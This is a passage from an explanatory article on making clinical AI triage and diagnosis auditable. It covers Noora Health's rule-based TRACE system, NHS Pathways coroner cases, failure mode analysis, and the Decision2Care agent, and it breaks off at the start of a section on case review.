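Software can record the difference. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) gives every statement about a patient one of four values: entailed, contradicted, both or unknown. "Both" covers a record that conflicts with itself, such as when one letter lists a penicillin allergy and another rules it out. When a rule joins two conditions with AND, one contradicted condition makes the whole rule contradicted. If the first condition is entailed and the second is unknown, the result is unknown. The caller whose note doesn't mention color would get "unknown" on the question about blood, while a caller who isn't vomiting would get "contradicted" even if nobody had mentioned blood.

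Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version of ALLMTS that allows an "unknown" answer, in which case the system asks the caller or hands the case to a nurse.

### Asking only when the answer matters

A tool that asked about every unknown would soon exhaust its users. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a way to ask fewer questions, using six clinical scores. One was HEART, which sorts patients with chest pain into low risk (0 to 3 points), moderate risk (4 to 6) and high risk (7 or more). An LLM marks each item as present, absent or unknown and copies the words that support its answer. If those exact words aren't in the note, the software changes the item to unknown. It then works out the range of possible scores:

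lowest score = known points + the fewest points the unknown items could add

highest score = known points + the most points the unknown items could add

Suppose a patient has 2 points so far and the only unknown item is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth 0 to 2 points. The final score could be anything from 2 to 4, which spans low and moderate risk, so the software prompts for the troponin result. If the patient had no points so far, the final score could only be 0 to 2, all of which is low risk, so the software wouldn't prompt for it.

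Vera Zúñiga compared this method with three others on 1,200 invented emergency cases. A program played the clinician who answers the questions, and in a second test it sometimes didn't know the answer or got it wrong. The first three methods in the table used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read the notes, while the last used a much stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, to run the whole process.

| Method | Questions per case | Accuracy | Under-triage | Accuracy, unreliable clinician | Under-triage, unreliable clinician |
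|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unmentioned items as normal | 0.21 | 91.2% | 8.5% | 88.0% | 8.4% |
| Ask about every unknown | 1.78 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Ask only if the category could change | 0.92 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| LLM decides what to ask | 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 0.5% |

Treating anything unmentioned as normal under-triaged about one patient in 12, the most of the four methods. It still had the highest accuracy with the unreliable clinician, because cases without a decision were counted as wrong and this method asked so few questions that it seldom got "I don't know" as an answer. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these tools.

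The strong LLM did as well as the rules when the clinician's answers were reliable, and Vera Zúñiga doesn't claim that the rules are more accurate than a capable LLM. The rules' advantage is that they never decide too early, as the LLM did in 2.7% of cases with the unreliable clinician. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests the same skill by letting LLMs answer "unable to determine" when a case lacks the facts to determine a score. According to Vera Zúñiga, it found that models both gave an answer when the facts were insufficient and held back when they were sufficient.

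Half of the cases were chosen to leave the risk category open, so the 8.5% isn't an estimate for real clinics. The harm from treating unmentioned items as normal depends on how incomplete the notes are. In a further simulation with perfect reading of the notes, this approach was 96% accurate when 10% of the items were missing and 82% when half were. Real notes can leave out a lot. Among 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to settle the category, and for HEART only 13% did.

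### Three variations on the design

ALLMTS reads notes of about 80 words. *GuideTree* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to records used in insurance and clinical reviews, which typically contain 23 to 29 documents and sometimes more than 100. Its rules join yes-or-no checks with AND and OR. To qualify for one Chinese outpatient program, a patient with type 2 diabetes needs a confirmed diagnosis from a sufficiently large hospital, blood sugar results above a threshold, a history of at least a year, and at least one complication. Developers can reuse each check with different settings, such as another diagnosis code or threshold.

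Each check opens only certain kinds of documents. To confirm nerve damage, for example, one check looks for the diagnosis in discharge papers and another for abnormal results in examination reports. The software uses short summaries to help choose which documents to open, and the LLM then reads those in full.

On the chronic disease cases, this method reached an F1 of 92%, compared with 56% when the same LLM read the whole record at once. It gave the same final decision across five runs in 99% of cases, compared with 78% when the LLM read the whole record. A tree written by experts did about equally well on both measures, so the method mainly saves the experts' time.

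GuideTree has a similar problem with unmentioned findings. Ge and colleagues traced 42 failures after deployment. The largest group, 18, came from checks that missed the relevant evidence because of how the software chose documents. A check can answer only true or false, so a missed document can look the same in the log as a patient who doesn't qualify. Changes to the system, such as letting a check open more kinds of documents, fixed about two-thirds of these failures.

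Rules can also check the LLM's reading before anyone relies on it. In *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* (Prenosil et al., 2025), GPT-4 extracted facts from 206 reports of prostate cancer scans, and an expert system checked them against rules based on specialist medical knowledge. The combined system identified which patients qualified for a study with an F1 of 1.00, the same as physicians, while GPT-4 alone scored 0.63. For recognizing recurrent cancer, the combined system scored 1.00 and GPT-4 alone scored 0.95. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better without help. Rules like these can catch a fact that is impossible or conflicts with another, but they can't catch a plausible misreading.

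*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) limits the LLM in a different way and leaves the decision to the clinician. The clinician asks a question, such as when to give a second dose, and the LLM picks a guideline and replies with line numbers. Software then prints those lines, so the answer can't contain invented text. The researchers tested the method on acute care guidelines from University College London Hospitals.

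The LLM can still choose the wrong lines. Three clinicians, all among the paper's authors, reviewed the answers to 96 questions. They rated four answers irrelevant and 62.5% "just right" in completeness. Another 29% contained unnecessary material and 8% had minor omissions, but none had a major one. The researchers had told the LLM to include a line when in doubt. When they asked instead for the smallest safe set of sentences, 17% of the answers had major omissions.

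Including every doubtful line works less well with long documents. On national guidelines averaging about 5,000 words, one model's answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers. The clinician must also decide how the printed lines apply to her patient, and the tool does not record that step.

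## Tracing a wrong decision to the step that caused it

Noora Health, a non-profit, helps train families in India to care for mothers, newborns and some other patients, and answers their questions after they leave hospital. Its nurses handle more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp, and their most urgent task is to spot emergencies. Until June 2026, Noora used an LLM both to decide whether a message described an emergency and to explain the decision. In its replacement, TRACE, an LLM reads the message and fixed rules make the decision. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the change, which was made largely so that staff could find and fix mistakes more easily.

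### An explanation for every message

In the first system, the LLM received a message and a list of danger signs, labeled the message as an emergency or not, and wrote out its reasoning. *Script Gap* (2025), which tested LLMs on Indian messages about maternal and newborn health, includes a similar prompt, with instructions to prefer "emergency" when in doubt and to explain the answer in a sentence or two.

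Nurses could overrule any label, so Noora Health could count the mistakes the nurses noticed. Finding the causes was harder, because someone had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time. If 10% of 50,000 monthly messages were mislabeled and the reasoning for each took two minutes to read, reading it all would take 167 hours a month. The reader would then have 5,000 explanations, any of which might not reflect how the model chose the label.

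Repairs were slow too, because all the instructions were in one prompt. A change that fixed one kind of mistake could cause another, so the team had to run a full evaluation before each release. The prompt also left out much of what the clinicians knew. They follow a decision tree that takes the patient's circumstances into account. A fever, for instance, is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. The clinicians had learned this tree through training and practice, and nobody had written it down.

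### From a message to a rule

TRACE handles each message in four steps:

1. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translates the message into English. Families write in seven languages, usually in Roman letters and often mixing languages in one sentence.
2. The LLM picks out symptoms from a vocabulary that the clinicians wrote, which maps 745 phrasings to 184 symptoms. "Jhatkay", for example, maps to seizure.
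3. It notes any context in the message, such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.
4. A rule engine combines the symptoms and context with the patient's stored profile and care program, and applies 231 rules.

Of these rules, 141 need only a symptom. The other 90 also need a second symptom or a particular context, as in most of these examples:

| Patient | Symptom | Also required | Emergency? |
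|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Seizure | Nothing | Yes |
| Pregnant | Burning urination | Fever | Yes |
| Pregnant | Leg pain | Leg swelling and redness | Yes |
| Recently gave birth | Leg swelling | Chest pain or trouble breathing | Yes |
| Pregnant | Baby moving less | Second or third trimester | Yes |
| Pregnant | Baby moving less | First trimester | No |

Suppose a woman who is seven months pregnant writes that her baby isn't moving. The record would contain the translation, the symptom "reduced fetal movement", the third trimester, and the rule that made this an emergency. If her stored profile wrongly put her in the first trimester and her message didn't mention the month, TRACE would miss the emergency, but a reviewer could see the wrong trimester in the record. TRACE doesn't ask patients for missing details, so, like ALLMTS, it treats unmentioned symptoms as absent.

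### More emergencies caught, and more false alarms

Jagga and colleagues compared four systems on 427 real queries, 147 of them emergencies. All four used the same LLM and translations. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated by randomly resampling the test set 10,000 times. The numbers of missed emergencies and false alarms follow from the recall and precision.

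| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: LLM with danger signs | 0.565 (0.483–0.646) | 0.654 (0.586–0.724) | 0.606 (0.539–0.669) | 64 | 44 |
| LLM with the rules in its prompt | 0.837 (0.776–0.891) | 0.586 (0.541–0.633) | 0.689 (0.645–0.732) | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE without step 3 | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 0.626 (0.577–0.679) | 0.706 (0.659–0.752) | 28 | 71 |
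| TRACE | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 0.620 (0.571–0.672) | 0.702 (0.655–0.748) | 28 | 73 |

The gain came from the rules. When the researchers replaced the danger signs in the old system's prompt with the rules and still let the LLM decide, missed emergencies fell from 64 to 24. This is partly because the rules express the same in-house protocol that the clinicians followed when they labeled the queries, and the old system had never been given that protocol in full.

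The total number of wrong answers fell only slightly, from 108 with the old system to 101 with TRACE. TRACE missed 36 fewer emergencies but raised 29 more false alarms, which is a good trade-off in emergency triage. More than half of its 65 additional flags were for real emergencies, whereas flagging messages at random from those the old system had left unflagged would have been right about 21% of the time.

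TRACE matched the clinicians' labels on 76% of the test queries. Two clinicians independently labeled all 769 queries in the full dataset and gave the same label to only 83%. The senior clinician decided the rest.

Jagga and colleagues conclude that auditability came with no measurable loss of quality, since the intervals for TRACE and for the LLM with the rules overlap. But TRACE missed four more emergencies, and a test with 147 emergencies can't rule out a real loss of a few percentage points. Both systems answered the same queries, so comparing their results on the queries where they differed would be a more sensitive test than checking whether the intervals overlap.

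TRACE cost 0.093 cents per query, about 1.5 times as much as the LLM with the rules but slightly less than the old system. At 50,000 queries a month, TRACE would cost about $47 and the LLM with the rules about $30, not counting translation, which all the systems need. The researchers still call the extra cost an obstacle to growth.

### Four mistakes and their owners

The researchers traced four of TRACE's mistakes on the queries they had used to develop it.

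| Message, shortened | What the LLM extracted | Result | Faulty step | Repair | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant, blood pressure is 167 | Severe hypertension | Missed emergency | Rule covers only pregnancies already marked high-risk | Extend it to all pregnancies | Clinicians |
| Nine months completed, date of operation has passed | No symptom | Missed emergency | No symptom or rule for an overdue pregnancy | Add both | Clinicians |
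| Fifth month, what to do about swelling on the baby's lungs? | Breathing difficulty | False alarm | LLM read a question about the fetus as the mother's symptom | Extract only symptoms the patient reports | Machine-learning team |
| One month since C-section, still bleeding | Prolonged bleeding after birth | False alarm | Rule covers any prolonged bleeding | Narrow it | Clinicians |

In the old system, a reviewer would have had to guess at these causes from four pieces of written reasoning. Here she can compare the message with the extracted symptoms, and the symptoms with the rules. The errors also need different people to fix them. A doctor can decide whether severe hypertension is an emergency in every pregnancy, but can't easily stop an LLM from misreading a hypothetical question.

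Reviewers may still disagree about which step is at fault. The woman with high blood pressure was enrolled in Noora Health's general health program, and the rule would have worked if someone had moved her to the program for high-risk pregnancies. The researchers blamed the rule, but another team might have blamed the failure to move her.

The overdue pregnancy case had two faults. If a reviewer had added only the missing symptom and rerun the case, TRACE would still have missed the overdue pregnancy, because no rule used that symptom. *ClinLens* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in tests of AI agents that analyze hospital data. The study put each analysis through a fixed series of checks and recorded the first one it failed. Of 1,010 analyses, 840 first failed at selecting the right episode of care, but this count gives little information about the later steps, because an early failure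 can hide others. In 111 submissions, the answer was correct but the work behind it was invalid, so a team that investigates only wrong answers will miss some faults.

TRACE is easier to examine than a group of AI agents that write freely to one another, because every message in TRACE goes through the same few steps, and each step has a limited set of ways to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" in a transcript from such a group as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Finding that step automatically is still a research problem.

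None of the four examples is a translation error, although the researchers list mistranslation as a possible cause. A reviewer could find one only by reading the original message in its own language. The paper doesn't report how many of the 101 errors in the main test came from each step, or how long repairs took before and after the change, so the claim that every error is traceable is supported only by the design and these four examples.

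### What nurses have reported since June

By the time of the paper, TRACE had triaged 152,421 queries in live use and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked about 5,100 of these flags (17.8%) as excessive.

In the test, 38% of the flags were false alarms. Part of the difference from live use must come from the messages. TRACE flagged 26% of the non-emergencies in the test, more than the share of all messages it flagged in live use, so the live messages were probably easier. Nurses may also leave some excessive flags uncorrected. Jagga and colleagues treated clinicians' labels as definitive because nurses work under time pressure and sometimes make mistakes when correcting labels. The team plans to check the nurses' corrections.

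The paper gives no matching figure for the old system, so it isn't clear whether false alarms, one of the main reasons for the redesign, have become less common.

Nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but this is limited evidence because they can only report the ones they notice. Also, if recall had risen as much in live use as in the test, missed emergencies should have fallen by more than half. Clinicians could better estimate how many were missed by reviewing a random sample of the roughly 124,000 unflagged messages.

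Nobody yet knows whether TRACE has improved patients' health. Noora Health is planning a randomized trial, but the trial will evaluate the whole WhatsApp service and may not isolate the effect of triage.

### Whether clinicians can add rules safely

Clinicians have added 48 rules since June, increasing the total by about a fifth. Jagga and colleagues say clinicians can add rules without a costly evaluation and without causing regressions, which are new errors in cases the system used to get right. The claim is partly true.

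Suppose any matching emergency rule is enough to flag a message. If R is the current set of rules and r is a new one, then:

messages flagged by R and r together = messages flagged by R ∪ messages flagged by r

The new rule can only add flags, so it can't cause a missed emergency, but it can cause false alarms. In the test, 119 of TRACE's 192 flags were correct. If a new rule flagged 20 more test messages and five were real emergencies, recall would rise from 81% to 84%, but precision would fall from 62% to 58% and F1 from 0.70 to 0.69. Each of the 48 rules might look sensible on its own and still add to the nurses' workload.

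False alarms can also harm patients the new rule doesn't cover. NHS England (2026) considered giving the most urgent ambulance response to every patient with any blueness of the skin or lips, but decided against it because the extra calls might delay ambulances for the sickest patients.

Narrowing a rule carries the opposite risk. Some bleeding a month after birth can be normal, but heavy bleeding can be an emergency. If the clinicians narrowed the fourth rule in the table to heavy bleeding, TRACE would miss a woman who was bleeding heavily but wrote only that the bleeding hadn't stopped.

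Changes to the vocabulary are harder to contain because the LLM receives the vocabulary as a reference when it extracts symptoms, so a new term changes its input for other messages too. After the clinicians add "overdue pregnancy", the LLM might apply it to a woman who is only asking how doctors calculate a due date. It might also use the new term in place of an old one that triggered a rule. Vocabulary changes therefore need the same kind of evaluation as prompt changes.

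A rule that uses only existing symptoms and context is much easier to check. Noora Health could run it on the stored extractions from past messages without using the LLM, and clinicians could read the messages whose labels changed.

### Rules that stopped working unnoticed

Hospitals have for decades used rules that clinicians and programmers edit by hand. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved an alert that reminded doctors to order a lead test for two-year-olds. Someone had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition specified a value to match, so both were always false and the alert never appeared.

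The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 177,000 alerts, though several could have been for the same child. The hospital did not routinely check that rules nobody meant to change still worked. Staff had not recorded the edit in the manual change database, and a software fault had damaged the automatic log, so the investigators had to restore backup tapes from before and after the alert stopped to find out what had changed.

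In another case, an alert about thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug, failed although nobody had edited its rule. The hospital had changed its internal code for the drug from 40 to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40. The alert kept working for patients whose records already had the old code, so the number of alerts fell only gradually. The fault lasted from November 2009 until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert and it didn't appear.

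Users notice sooner when a rule fires too often. After a software upgrade, the same hospital's system made recommendations that included a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, and users complained immediately. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital information chiefs, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, many caused by wrong entries in the lists of terms that rules depend on. TRACE's vocabulary is a list of this kind.

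A rule can also go wrong when hospital practice changes. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) investigated a sudden rise in the number of alerts about isolating infectious patients at Mayo Clinic. They found no error in the rule's logic and no recent edit to it. The rise came around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. A reviewer who replayed the rule on one patient would have found nothing wrong, but a chart of alerts per day showed the change.

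### Disputes over which step failed

England's NHS Pathways is a much larger rule-based triage system than Noora Health's. It supports more than 2.5 million assessments a month, including all calls to the 111 urgent-care line and more than half of 999 emergency calls. On calls, a trained handler, usually not a clinician, records the answers to the system's questions, which is roughly the LLM's job in TRACE. When a coroner warns that a fault in the system could cause more deaths, its owner has to reply, and the warning and reply are usually public.

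*Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Wiltshire, 2026) describes the death of a three-year-old boy from sepsis in 2022. His mother had told call handlers that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. The system that handled 999 calls in the area put these symptoms in the most urgent ambulance category, while NHS Pathways put them in the second most urgent. NHS England had told the coroner that NHS Pathways doesn't specifically ask about blue lips, so the fault looked like a missing question.

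In a later letter, NHS England went through the NHS Pathways questions in order and focused on a different one, the opening question of whether the patient is conscious. The boy had been drifting in and out of consciousness, and call handlers should record a child under five in that state as unconscious. If they also record that the child isn't breathing normally, the call goes into the most urgent category. On this account, the tree already covers such a child, and the risk is a wrong answer to the first question. But the inquest had heard that both systems triaged the boy correctly. The decision path let the coroner and NHS England identify the questions that mattered, but it didn't show whether the tree needed another one.

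Another coroner asked about a patient who died in February 2025 after brain surgery. NHS Pathways has no route for neurosurgery, and the coroner was concerned that call handlers had to choose between poor fits such as "head injury". NHS England replied that it can't write a question for every procedure, and that call handlers should use a separate route for patients who have discharge instructions. The route for vomiting includes a question about operations in the past seven days, but a call can reach an outcome before that question comes up, so the log may contain no answer to it.

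Some faults in NHS Pathways were easier to agree on. It used to assign symptoms of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, to the second ambulance category. After a death in 2018, a national review moved symptoms of life-threatening anaphylaxis to the first category, and the change took effect nationwide in October 2019. NHS Digital (2020), which then ran the system, said it knew of no earlier concern about the category. The route for children who vomit blood also lacked questions about breathlessness and confusion. NHS Digital added them in November 2021, two and a half years after a child's death (NHS Digital, 2022).

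These repairs were much slower than Noora Health's. An independent group of senior clinicians reviews changes to NHS Pathways, and the developers try them with a few services before national release. This gives them a chance to catch side effects, but patients elsewhere remain exposed to the old fault until then.

### Which failures a log can reveal

The errors in TRACE, the hospital alerts and NHS Pathways fall into six failure modes. The table applies when the log contains the original message, the tree the software used, every answer with the words it was based on, and the rules that fired.

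| Failure mode | What goes wrong | What a reviewer can see in the log | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread input | A translation or transcript changes the meaning | A mismatch with the original message | Knowledge of the language |
| Wrong tree | The software uses questions or rules meant for another kind of patient | The chosen tree and the patient's recorded details | Sometimes facts missing from the record, such as recent surgery |
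| Wrong answer at a node | The LLM or call handler answers a question incorrectly | An answer that doesn't fit the message | The patient's own account, if the message was incomplete |
| Wrong rule | A threshold, scope or level of urgency is wrong | The rule that fired, or one that nearly did | Clinical judgment, and outcome data if the rule is too lenient |
| Missing rule | No rule covers the patient's condition | No rule fired, as for a healthy patient | Outcome data, or a clinician who recognizes the emergency |
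| Faulty guideline | The rules match the guideline, but the guideline is wrong | Correct answers and correctly applied rules | Outcome data from many patients |

The first three are the easiest to find in a log, because the record usually contains evidence of the mistake. For example, CPGPrompt tends to read "denies neurological deficits" as a yes, an error anyone could spot by comparing the answer with the note.

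The error in the last row is the hardest to detect. In *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, Harris (2026) was concerned that NHS Pathways has no question about whether a bleed is under control, after an 82-year-old man bled to death from a wound on his foot. NHS England listed the questions it does include, such as whether blood is spurting or soaking through a dressing. For bleeding like his, these questions lead to the second most urgent ambulance category, in line with national guidance. A different system had handled the man's call and assigned the same category. The coroner concluded that the call should have been in the most urgent category by the time he stopped responding, though upgrading it would not have saved him. If the guidance is too lenient for this kind of bleeding, every log will look correct.

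Even an obvious mistake goes unnoticed if nobody reads the log. A nurse usually notices a false alarm and can report it, but a missed emergency looks like a routine message until somebody learns what happened to the patient. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* describes how researchers in Denmark found such cases by linking population registries to 94,488 emergency calls that hadn't received the most urgent response. They found that 152 of the callers had died the same day. An outside panel of specialists then reviewed the patients' charts and call recordings to judge whether a more urgent response could have prevented each death.

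Noora Health could do something similar by asking families or hospitals what happened to a sample of patients whose messages TRACE didn't flag. Counting only deaths would miss too many failures, since many patients survive a delay.

### Looking for failures in advance

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for faults before they cause harm. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found it in 48 of 62 studies. A team maps a process as a sequence of steps, lists the ways each step can fail, and scores each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detectability. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* uses scores from 1 to 10, with a higher detectability score for failures that are harder to detect. The product is the risk priority number:

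RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

A decision path suits this method because it already consists of separate steps. Here is how a team might score three of TRACE's mistakes, with invented numbers:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags normal bleeding after birth | 3 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| LLM reads a question about the baby as the mother's symptom | 3 | 5 | 3 | 45 |
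| No rule for an overdue pregnancy | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |

The missing rule ranks first, although it affects the fewest patients, because it is dangerous and hard to notice. Even before writing a new rule, clinicians could reduce the risk by reviewing a sample of unflagged messages every week, which might lower the detectability score to 4 and the RPN to 96.

The scores are only as accurate as the team's estimates. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as slow and heavily dependent on experts' experience. A traceable system could supply some of the numbers. If reviewers assign each confirmed error to a step, Noora Health can count how often each failure mode occurs. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) shows how to get evidence on severity. The researchers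 identified 178 failures in 148 patients, and a clinician rated the harm each failure would probably cause if someone followed the system's advice without checking it.

Multiplying the scores can also rank failures poorly. A failure that would almost certainly kill a patient but is very rare and moderately hard to detect could score 10 × 1 × 4 = 40, just below the score for the nuisance alarm about normal bleeding. A clinical team should therefore review the most severe failure modes whatever their RPN.

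Few developers of AI software seem to have applied the method so far. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that most studies outside traditional safety-critical fields such as self-driving cars only discuss how hazard analysis might apply to machine learning.

FMEA examines steps one at a time, so it can miss failures caused by how steps combine. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a report on proton therapy, also lists fault tree analysis, which starts with a bad outcome and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. In NHS Pathways, the question about recent surgery might pass an FMEA because its wording is clear and a "yes" leads to a clinical assessment. A team that started from the outcome "a patient with complications after surgery waits too long" would be more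 likely to notice that some calls end before anyone asks about surgery.

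## Recording the probability of every option at every step

A decision tree like NHS Pathways has its sequence of questions set in advance. Hospital doctors investigating an emergency admission decide what to order next after seeing the latest result. If an AI agent works this way, a reviewer needs to see the options it had at each step as well as the one it took.

Bao and colleagues published such an agent, Decision2Care, in November 2026. It diagnoses emergency patients, proposes treatment and estimates their risk of dying, all without writing any text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option on a list, and ordinary software, called the controller, applies a fixed rule to those probabilities.

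### How the agent takes a step

The model is usually Jev, which Zhou and Chen also used with their radiology graphs. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the company TypeSafe AI announced it on September 15, 2026. Such models are called decision models, or System One models after psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgment.

Decision2Care puts two kinds of question to the model. A choice question has K named options, and the model returns a probability for each:

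pₖ = P(oₖ | s, q), where p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = 1

Here q is the question, oₖ is one of the options, and s is the patient data collected so far. A yes-or-no question, such as whether to order a lipase test now, returns a single probability. *SO-Arena* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and notes that an ordinary LLM can also supply the probabilities if software reads how strongly the model favors each option.

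A work-up goes like this:

1. The agent starts with the patient's history and sex.
2. A choice question offers the remaining actions: physical examination, vital signs, laboratory tests, imaging, the home medication list, or a final diagnosis. The controller carries out the most probable one.
3. Further questions fill in the details. For laboratory tests, the model ranks groups of tests, then answers a yes-or-no question about each test, and the controller orders those that reach 0.5.
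4. The results join the patient data, and the agent returns to step 2.
5. Once "final diagnosis" is the most probable action, the agent works down the US catalog of diagnosis codes, from chapter to single code.

An average case takes 233 questions. The log records each question with the patient data at that moment, the probability of every option and the rule. Because the agent can only pick from lists, it can't order a test that doesn't exist. *System 1 agents* (2026) uses the same design for agents that run research software inside a hospital, partly because LLMs sometimes call software tools that don't exist.

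With the chest-pain tree, a reviewer can check each answer against the patient's message, and the tree specifies the next step. Decision2Care's log records the path the agent took, but nobody prescribed that path. The reviewer might see that a lipase test wasn't ordered because its probability was 0.4, but she needs an outside standard, such as a guideline, to judge whether 0.4 was too low.

Bao and colleagues made that comparison for whole groups of patients. In ten of the 12 diseases they studied, at least 71% of work-ups included a test that the guideline bases the diagnosis on, but only 49% did for heart failure and 52% for heart attacks. Nearly half of the heart attack work-ups therefore included neither a troponin test nor an electrocardiogram, though a fixed decision tree could have required them.

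### A clot in the lung after gallbladder surgery

One of the paper's patients had pain in the right upper abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. The cause was a pulmonary embolism (a clot in a lung artery), which doctors often miss.

| Point in the work-up | Probability of pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|
| History only | 0.05 |
| After the abdominal CT scan | 0.45 |
| After the chest CT scan | 0.96 |

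At the start, the leading diagnosis was cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, with a probability of 0.89. The patient's gallbladder had already been removed, but the history gave cholecystitis as the reason. A reviewer can see that the agent didn't stop at this first diagnosis, and that the chest scan decided the final one.

However, the researchers obtained these probabilities after the work-up, so they did not affect it. At each recorded step, they asked the model a separate question with 12 diseases and "other" as the options. The agent ordered the chest scan by answering a different choice question, about the next action, and the log also contains the probabilities for that question. The 0.45 comes from the same model and the same data, but it can't be taken as the reason the agent ordered the scan.

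The case is also atypical, because the researchers chose it for the size of the change. Across all admissions, the correct disease ranked first 71% of the time based on the history alone and 93% of the time after the work-up. Test results changed the leading disease from wrong to right in 23% of admissions and from right to wrong in fewer than 1%.

In about a third of work-ups, at least one step raised the probability of the correct disease by 0.2 or more. In 75% of those work-ups, the largest rise came from a test in a guideline, whereas an action picked at random would be such a test about 30% of the time. This is good evidence that the probabilities respond to the findings doctors would consider decisive.

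### Results on 546 admissions

The researchers tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent that writes its reasoning and orders as text and can run on a hospital's own servers. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes the original MIRA, which questions a simulated patient and has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options for ordering tests and treatment.

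| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy, cholecystitis | Median time | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 77.7% | 2.2 s | $0.0024 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 81.2% | 92.7 s | $0.0376 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 85.7% | 92.4 s | $0.1266 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 91.0% | 100.1 s | $0.1460 |

Decision2Care was about as accurate as MIRA-v2 with the weakest of the three LLMs, and significantly less accurate than MIRA-v2 with the other two. Its speed matters for auditing because a reviewer can rerun a case dozens of times in a couple of minutes.

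The two agents started with slightly different information. Decision2Care received the written history, while MIRA-v2 had to get it from a simulated patient instructed to withhold what had happened in the emergency department. The written history revealed some of these details in 164 of the 546 admissions. They probably helped Decision2Care little, since its accuracy was the same on the benchmark cases without them, after adjusting for the mix of diseases.

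Decision models that write no text may be less accurate on harder problems. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 86 public medical tasks. Three of them were 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate than text-writing models of the same family. On tasks that required clinical judgment, the gaps for the two models with public weights were 11 and 15 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models do worse because they have no intermediate steps for combining several findings.

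More than half of Decision2Care's shortfall against GLM-5 and Claude came from cholecystitis. It gave 144 wrong answers for this disease over five runs, and 103 of them were codes for gallstones without cholecystitis. In 139 of the 144, cholecystitis was among its five most likely diagnoses. These errors matter because gallbladder inflammation affects treatment. Decision2Care ordered antibiotics for 98% of the cholecystitis patients whom every agent diagnosed correctly, but only 81% of all cholecystitis patients.

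An answer counted as correct if it matched the diagnosis recorded for the admission, which may rest on information that arrived later. The agent could also see only test results that were already in the records. A report existed for 72% of its requests for CT scans, 63% for ultrasound and 15% for MRI. The chest scan that revealed the embolism was available only because the patient's doctors had ordered one. In live use, every order would lead to a real test, and nobody knows whether the extra results would improve the agent's diagnoses or mislead it.

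### Removing one piece of evidence

Bao and colleagues ran ablation tests on the final diagnosis, removing one source at a time from each patient's collected data.

| Evidence removed | Patients who had it | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 |
| Lipase and amylase | 152 | −9.9 |
| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 |

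The diagnosis of pancreatitis depended on the right tests, lipase and amylase. These enzymes leak into the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. Among the 37 pancreatitis patients with an enzyme result, removing that result reduced the number of correct diagnoses by a net 20, while removing any other source left accuracy unchanged.

Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed overall accuracy by at most 1.3 points, though other findings may have carried the same information. The experiment repeated only the final diagnosis, so the agent could not order something else when a result was missing.

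Jev doesn't always return the same probabilities for the same data. When the researchers repeated the agent's decisions to treat, the probabilities shifted by 0.012 on average, and 73 of 3,875 crossed the 0.5 threshold. Small shifts can add up over a whole work-up, and in five complete runs, only 451 of the 546 patients got the same diagnosis every time. A change in one patient's diagnosis might therefore be noise, though a loss of 20 diagnoses out of 37 is far too large to be.

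### Deciding which cases a clinician should check

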